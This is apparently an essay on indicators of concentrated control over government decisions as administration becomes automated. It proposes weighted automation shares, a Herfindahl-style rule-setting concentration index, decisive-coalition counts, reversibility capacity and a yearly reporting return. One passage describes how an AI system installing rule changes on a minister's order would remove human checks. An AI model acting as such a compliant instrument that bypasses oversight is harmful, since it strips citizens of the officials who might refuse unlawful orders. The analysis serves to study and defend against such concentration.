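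Suppose a country has ten harmful automated systems and ten offices where officials do just as much harm deciding cases by hand. If investigators discover half of the automated failures but only one in ten of the manual ones, they will publish five reports about software and one about officials. Someone who counted the reports would think automation was five times as dangerous. Automated failures can also be undercounted, since an agency that never checks its automated decisions may not discover that anything is wrong.

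Michigan's error rates can't fill this gap, even though the agency reviewed every fraud finding that nobody had appealed. The rates come from a system that people already knew was faulty, and they cover accusations of fraud, which are much harder to get right than child benefit awards. The Nordic agencies mostly use automation to award benefits, so the error rate there could be far lower, but Sweden's auditors found too few checks to tell.

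## Turning the share into an indicator of concentrated control

People use an indicator when they can't directly observe what they care about, which here is how few people could change what the public gets from government. A good indicator tracks that number. Agencies can count it, its values can be compared from year to year, and nobody can change it without changing how decisions are actually made.

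The fully automated share only partly indicates concentrated control. It tracks the removal of officials from individual cases, and so the loss of people who might refuse or delay unlawful orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* raises this risk. The share doesn't show whether those officials had been restraining anyone, or how many people must now agree before the rules change. It can also miss serious harm, as it would have in the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

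Germany and Sweden have shown that governments can count fully automated decisions, but Sweden's total number of decisions was an estimate. If the true total for 2019 was 10% higher than the estimate, the fully automated share was 74% rather than 82%.

Comparing years is harder because governments keep adding and retiring services. Straub and colleagues studied 377 active British services and had data on 457 that the government had retired. When one new benefit replaces several old ones, the share can jump even if software and officials divide the work as before. In the year of the change, a statistics office could calculate the share for both the old and the new list of services to show how much of the jump comes from the change in the list.

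The share is also easy to manipulate. Within two years, the United Arab Emirates plans to move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, which can act with little supervision. Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of a finance company, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% is achievable if it includes services that AI only assists. If those services count, a government could reach its target while officials still made every decision.

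### Weighting decisions by what is at stake

The plain share gives a routine tax notice the same weight as the end of someone's benefit. Two invented countries illustrate how much this matters. Each makes 100 million tax decisions and 10 million decisions to end a benefit in a year.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tax decisions | 90 million | 50 million |
| Automated benefit terminations | 1 million | 9 million |
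| Plain share | 83% | 54% |
| Weighted share, if a termination counts as 20 tax decisions | 37% | 77% |

The weighted share multiplies each kind of decision by its weight before adding them up:

**Weighted share = sum of (weight × fully automated decisions) ÷ sum of (weight × all decisions)**

For A, this gives (90 + 20 × 1) ÷ (100 + 20 × 10), or 110 ÷ 300. For B, it gives (50 + 20 × 9) ÷ 300, or 230 ÷ 300.

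A leads in the plain share because tax makes up 91% of all decisions and A automates more of its tax decisions. With a weight of 20, terminations make up two-thirds of the total, and B leads because it automates nine times as many of them. The countries tie at 63% when a termination counts as five tax decisions. B leads at any higher weight, so people who disagree about whether the right weight is 10 or 50 would still agree that B has the higher share.

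B is also more worrying if people fear that a minister might cut off opponents' benefits, since nine out of ten terminations there need no official. A's software would be more useful to a minister who wanted to overcharge opponents on their tax. The weights therefore depend on which kind of abuse people worry about, so they can't be set from data alone.

Weighting decisions by the money involved would make a company's €10 million tax assessment count as much as 10,000 benefit payments of €1,000. It would be better to base the weights on how much of a person's income is at stake, how soon losing it would hurt, and how easily someone could correct a mistake. A wrongly stopped benefit can leave a tenant behind on the rent within weeks, even if the agency later makes up the missed payments in full.

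Agencies shouldn't set the weights for their own decisions, because they know which weights would make them look better. The government has the same conflict of interest. A statistics office or an audit office that answers to parliament would be a better choice.

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, which proposes an index of who holds power over AI, recommends the Delphi method, which such an office could use. Experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and can revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for prominent members to dominate. A panel on benefits and taxes should include claimants and case workers, who may know more than academics about what happens when a payment stops.

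The office should publish the weights before it collects the figures and keep them for several years. Otherwise, it could create or hide a trend by adjusting them. It should also recalculate the results with other plausible weights. This step, called sensitivity analysis, is part of the OECD and European Commission handbook that *The AI Power Disparity Index* cites. In the example, B is ahead at every weight from 10 to 50, but A is ahead at a weight of 2, with 77% against 57%. A panel that considered 2 plausible could therefore not say which country had the higher share.

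The weighted share can also change because the number of decisions changes. If B doubled its terminations to 20 million and still automated 90% of them, its weighted share would rise from 77% to 82%. Using one year's volumes to calculate every year's share would remove this effect. The office should still publish the actual volumes, because a sudden increase in decisions against people can be a warning, as it was with Robodebt.

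### Measuring who can change the rules

Neither version of the share shows whether one body or many could change the software. A separate measure can do this. For each rule-setting authority, take its share of all automated decisions, square it, and add up the squares:

**Rule-setting concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²**

The result is 1 if a single authority sets the rules for every automated decision. If sixteen authorities each set the rules for an equal share of the decisions, it is 16 × (1/16)², or 0.0625. Competition regulators use the same sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

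Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal authorities that would produce the same concentration. If one authority has 60% of automated decisions and four others have 10% each, the concentration is 0.40, equivalent to 2.5 equal authorities. Counting the authorities would give five, which makes control seem more dispersed than it is.

The Swedish National Audit Office found that three of 13 agencies made 80% of the automated decisions in 2019. If each agency set its own rules, the concentration was at least 0.22, equivalent to fewer than five agencies making equal numbers of decisions. It would be higher if the three made unequal numbers of decisions.

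The calculation requires deciding who counts as an authority. Parliament can change the law behind every decision, so counting parliament would give a value of 1 in almost every country. Counting every programmer who can edit the code would give a value close to zero. A more useful choice is the lowest body that can put a change into use without another body's consent. If several bodies must agree, they count as one authority, and the number of approvals goes into a separate field.

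Shared software can make control look more dispersed than it is. Suppose sixteen municipalities automatically decide equal numbers of housing benefit applications. The concentration is 0.0625 if measured by who is legally responsible. But twelve of the municipalities use a program from the same supplier, which can update the rules for all twelve overnight. The concentration measured by who controls the code is 0.75² + 4 × 0.0625², or about 0.58, which is higher than if two authorities each decided half the applications.

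Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, makes a similar point about Northpointe, a company whose software has helped American courts estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Northpointe's chief executive can influence many decisions by telling engineers which understanding of fairness to build into the program, while a judge who ignored the software would change only her own cases.

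An agency should report both who is legally responsible for automated decisions and who controls the code that makes them. If control of the code is much more concentrated than legal responsibility, many offices depend on the same software. This would not prove that one person controls them all. Germany's states share their tax software, for example, but several governments have to agree on changes to it.

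The concentration measure also ignores how much a government automates. A country with one small automated process scores 1, even if officials make all its other decisions. Another figure, the largest share of all decisions that any one authority could change alone, accounts for this. Suppose that in both invented countries one agency handles tax and another handles benefits. With the weight of 20, B's benefits agency could change 60% of the total and its tax agency 17%. In A, the benefits agency could change 7% and the tax agency 30%. A minister who gained control of a single agency could therefore change up to 60% of all decisions in B, compared with up to 30% in A.

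Combining all these measures in one score would be a mistake. If the score were the weighted share multiplied by the concentration, a country that divided responsibility among more authorities could automate far more terminations without raising its score. *The AI Power Disparity Index* lists reducing power to a single number as a common mistake in measuring it. Publishing the measures side by side would let readers see which one had changed.

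### Whether anyone can stop or reverse a change

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow, and that anyone predicting either has to explain why the ways of correcting that concentration would fail. This is a fair objection to relying only on the share and the concentration measure. One agency might control 90% of a country's automated decisions and still be unable to abuse them because an auditor must approve each rule change and a court can suspend it.

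Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, offer a way to describe such restraints using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. A group is a decisive coalition if its members can settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if removing any one member would take away that power. They propose tracking the size, membership and distribution of minimal coalitions.

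The size of an IT department is a poor measure of how much it restrains a minister who wants to change a rule. Suppose the minister can order the change and any one of 20 programmers can install it. There are then 20 minimal coalitions, each consisting of the minister and one programmer, and 19 programmers could refuse without stopping the change. If an auditor must also sign, every minimal coalition consists of the minister, the auditor and one programmer. An auditor whom nobody can bypass therefore restrains the minister more than 20 interchangeable programmers do. If an AI system could install the change on the minister's order, the minister would not need a programmer.

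Agencies should therefore report which approvals nobody can bypass, and whether whoever wants a change can dismiss the person who approves it. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, one actor's power over another depends partly on what the other would lose by refusing. An auditor who would lose her job by refusing has a strong reason to sign.

The time between approving a change and applying it also matters. Country B's software issues about 25,000 terminations on an average day, and the example sets no upper limit. A change that takes effect overnight could end benefits for tens of thousands of people before a journalist or judge heard about it. With 30 days' public notice, someone might challenge the change before it affected anyone. But a long delay would be harmful if the agency needed to fix an error, so it should report the time for planned changes and emergency corrections separately.

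Agencies also need to record who can halt a system, whether that person needs permission from whoever set the rules, and when staff last tested the procedure. The effect of a halt depends on the kind of decision. If officials stop automatic terminations, people keep their benefits while someone investigates, but if they stop automatic awards, new applicants may get nothing unless staff can take over. This is one reason to count awards, refusals, terminations and demands for repayment separately, and another is that the weights depend on whether a decision grants something or takes it away.

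Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess their ability to restore human decision-making, which they call reversibility capacity. Suppose an official needs half an hour to examine a termination and works 1,500 hours a year. Each official can examine 3,000 cases a year, so B would need about 3,300 officials to handle all 10 million. If it has 300, they could handle 9%. They would handle fewer if they know only the complicated cases and nobody has trained them in the rest.

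If an agency that decides benefits cuts staff before it introduces software, it might have too few experienced officials left to check the software or replace it if it fails. Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not AI Government Is Already Here* (2026) reports that the US General Services Administration followed this order, planning to automate a million work hours a year after losing nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. Its staff don't decide benefits, though, because the agency mainly manages buildings and purchasing for the rest of the government.

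Existing staffing figures provide only part of the information needed. The German federal government reports 6,869 unfilled posts in the country's tax offices for 2024, as well as the number of employees, but neither figure shows how many employees could assess an income tax return from beginning to end.

Appeals and reversals show whether people can get wrong decisions changed, but a low appeal rate can be misleading. In Michigan, few people appealed against fraud findings that were mostly wrong. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) warns that systems can become safer in operation but harder to contest politically if institutions deal with failures before they become public disputes. A fall in appeals might mean that decisions improved, that staff corrected complaints informally, or that people gave up. Agencies should also have officials re-examine a random sample of decisions and report how many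 were wrong, including mistakes in people's favour.

### Clicks, split decisions and AI agents

An agency under pressure to reduce its automated share could add an official without giving that person any real influence. *The Chancellor Trap* describes a subtler version, in which officials keep formal sign-off but lose practical control because software has already selected, ranked and summarised what they see. An official might read the whole file and still have no chance of noticing that the software left out a document.

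Computer logs can show whether anyone opened a file and for how long, but not whether they read it. An official who knows about the log can leave the file open while doing something else. The rate at which officials change the software's proposals is also ambiguous. A rate of 1% could mean that officials approve almost everything without checking, or that the software is right 99% of the time.

Auditors could get clearer evidence by testing officials with 200 drafts containing errors that a careful reader would notice, and withdrawing the drafts before they reached the public. If officials rejected only 20, their review would be catching 10% of the errors. The result would apply only to the kinds of error the auditors had chosen, and officials might be more careful if they knew about the test. Auditors would therefore have to vary the drafts and their timing.

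Agencies can also change the share by splitting decisions. Suppose software makes 50 of an agency's 100 decisions, and the agency then splits each of those 50 into three notices, on identity, eligibility and amount. The software now issues 150 of 200 decisions, and the share rises from 50% to 75%. Splitting the manual decisions instead would lower the share to 25%. Counting one decision per person, benefit and period would prevent both changes. For benefits that people claim at different intervals, the agency could also report how many different people received a decision.

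AI agents make counting harder because they can take many steps in a single case. *Governing with agentic AI*, a 2026 article by an OECD working group, describes systems that plan their own steps and use other tools to reach a goal, while a person sets the goal and the limits. Suppose an agent takes 39 steps to handle a disability claim, including requesting medical records, comparing them with the law and drafting a decision, and an official then approves the decision as the 40th step. Software has performed 98% of the steps, but the case adds nothing to the share of fully automated decisions if the official examined it.

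The administrative decision should remain the unit of measurement because it changes the claimant's position. The return should record whether the official could see the original evidence or only the agent's summary. Setting an agent's goal is not the same as examining the cases it later decides, so those cases are fully automated if nobody examines them.

Agents also make it harder to identify who sets the rules. If people tell an agent to award a benefit to anyone "unable to work" and leave it to interpret those words, the model's interpretation becomes part of the rule. A supplier could change thousands of decisions by updating the model, even if nobody at the agency edits a rule. Agencies should therefore report model updates and new instructions as rule changes, and test the agent on the same set of old cases before and after each change.

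Honest mistakes can distort the figures as much as deliberate manipulation. An auditor could check the figures by drawing a random sample of decisions that an agency calls partly automated and counting how many were approved without anyone opening the file. If the auditor found 100 such cases in a sample of 400, the best estimate of their share would be 25%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Country B reports a million partly automated terminations, so about 250,000 of them would have been approved without examination.

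### Proposals and indexes that already exist

Moon and Boudreaux's proposal comes closest to an indicator of concentrated control. They say no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making, and recommend that governments track how the make-up of decisive coalitions changes. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions. Their measures would be a better guide to who can change the rules than the fully automated share is. But an agency would first have to identify the decisive coalitions for each process, and informal influence could make that difficult.

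*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) proposes measures for the economy, culture and politics. One economic measure is the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, which resembles a fully automated share for companies. The political measures include the complexity of legislation and AI's role in legal processes, policy and security. The informal website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators on the same theme. These proposals concern AI, so a count based on them could leave out rule-based systems.

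Official indexes measure things other than the share of decisions made without human involvement. The OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026) benchmarks governments' efforts to lay the foundations for digital transformation. A government could score well whether software or officials made its decisions. UNSW's *TDS Global Index*, a planned index of trust in digital government services, would draw on expert evaluations. Experts could judge whether people have reason to trust a service, but they would need the agency's records to know how many decisions it automates.

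The US government's yearly inventory counts uses of AI. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses supported service delivery and benefits processing. Like the number of entries in a public register, the number of uses can't be used as a measure of the number of decisions.

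The inventory also depends on what agencies choose or are required to report. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) notes that the inventory exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and national security uses, and that auditors have found agencies' inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

Atkinson and O'Bryan tested a method that needs no government cooperation. They ran a commercial detector of AI-generated text on about 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese sources, mostly government bodies. The detector flagged almost nothing in documents from 2021. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. The detector can make mistakes, and a press release written with AI is weak evidence of who decides benefit claims.

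Researchers could look for similar traces of automated decisions. They could ask volunteers for their decision notices and compare when each person applied with when the agency decided. If an agency said that officials examined every case but issued many decisions within seconds in the middle of the night, its claim would be hard to believe. Slow decisions would not prove that an official was involved, because software can hold a finished decision until the next morning.

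Ferrari Zumbini, Conticelli and Parona's *Questionnaire*, part of a comparison of national laws, is a useful template for questions to governments. It asks whether public authorities rely on automation or AI, to what extent, and in which areas. Unlike a survey limited to AI, it would cover a rule-based benefit system. Asking for the number of decisions as well would make the answers easier to compare.

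### A minimum yearly return

None of these efforts replaces a count by the agencies themselves. The return below would have one row for each automated process. The example entries describe benefit terminations in the fictional country B.

| Field | Invented entry | Existing sources that could help |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions, with mass adjustments listed separately | 10 million; no mass adjustments | Agencies' case statistics; the Swedish count |
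| Fully automated decisions | 9 million | Germany's *Autofallquote*; the Swedish count |
| Approvals without opening the file | 250,000 | Case system logs, checked by sampling |
| Awards, refusals, terminations and demands for repayment | All terminations | Kela's list of decision types, which lacks numbers |
| Fixed rules or a learned model, including in any risk filter | Fixed rules; no filter | The Swedish survey; public registers of algorithms, where complete |
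| Who is legally responsible and who controls the code | Benefits agency; one contractor | UK algorithm records, for the responsible body |
| Approvals nobody can bypass, and time until a change takes effect | Two; one day | The documentation that Finnish law requires |
| Who can halt the system, and when staff last tested this | Head of the agency; never | A new record at each agency |
| Officials who could decide cases by hand | 300, enough for 9% of cases | Staffing figures from Germany and Norway, in part |
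| Appeals, reversals and errors in a random sample | 2% appealed; 40% of appeals succeeded; 15% of the sample wrong | Tribunal statistics; agencies' own checks; audits |

The row would show a reader several problems that a plain national share of 54% would not. Software ends most of the benefits, one contractor controls the code, and a change to it takes effect the next day. The agency would have too few officials to take over, and the random sample contains far more errors than the appeals revealed.

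The return needn't take much work. The 13 Swedish agencies had 112 automated processes in 2019, so they would have filed 112 rows. One more row per agency could give the total for all its other decisions, which the broad version of the share needs for its denominator. The hardest fields to fill in would probably be those that depend on old case systems. An agency should be allowed to enter an estimate there if it labels the estimate and explains how staff arrived at it.

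A government could start with agencies that make more than 100,000 decisions a year. It should also include any smaller process in which software can refuse an application, end a benefit or demand money back, because a threshold based only on volume would miss some of the most harmful decisions. Municipalities that share a program could file a joint report that lists each one's number of decisions.

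Democracies need the return as much as other countries do. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different political regimes and found that features that enable authoritarian use, such as overreliance on automation and gaps in oversight, don't correspond neatly to regime type. It also found that these features don't necessarily depend on accurate or advanced AI, which is another reason to include rule-based systems.

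Agencies could collect the figures, a statistics office could publish them, and an audit office could check a sample. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes metrics for the automation of AI research, likewise gives roles to companies, governments and outside organisations. Outside researchers would be especially useful here because they could check an agency's claims against the notices people receive.

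Some details would have to stay secret, such as the limits in a tax agency's risk filter, but the number of automated decisions rarely would. Police and security agencies could give their full returns to a parliamentary committee and publish only totals. Leaving these agencies out, as the American inventory does with defence and intelligence, would exclude some of the decisions where a leader would most want fewer people able to refuse orders.
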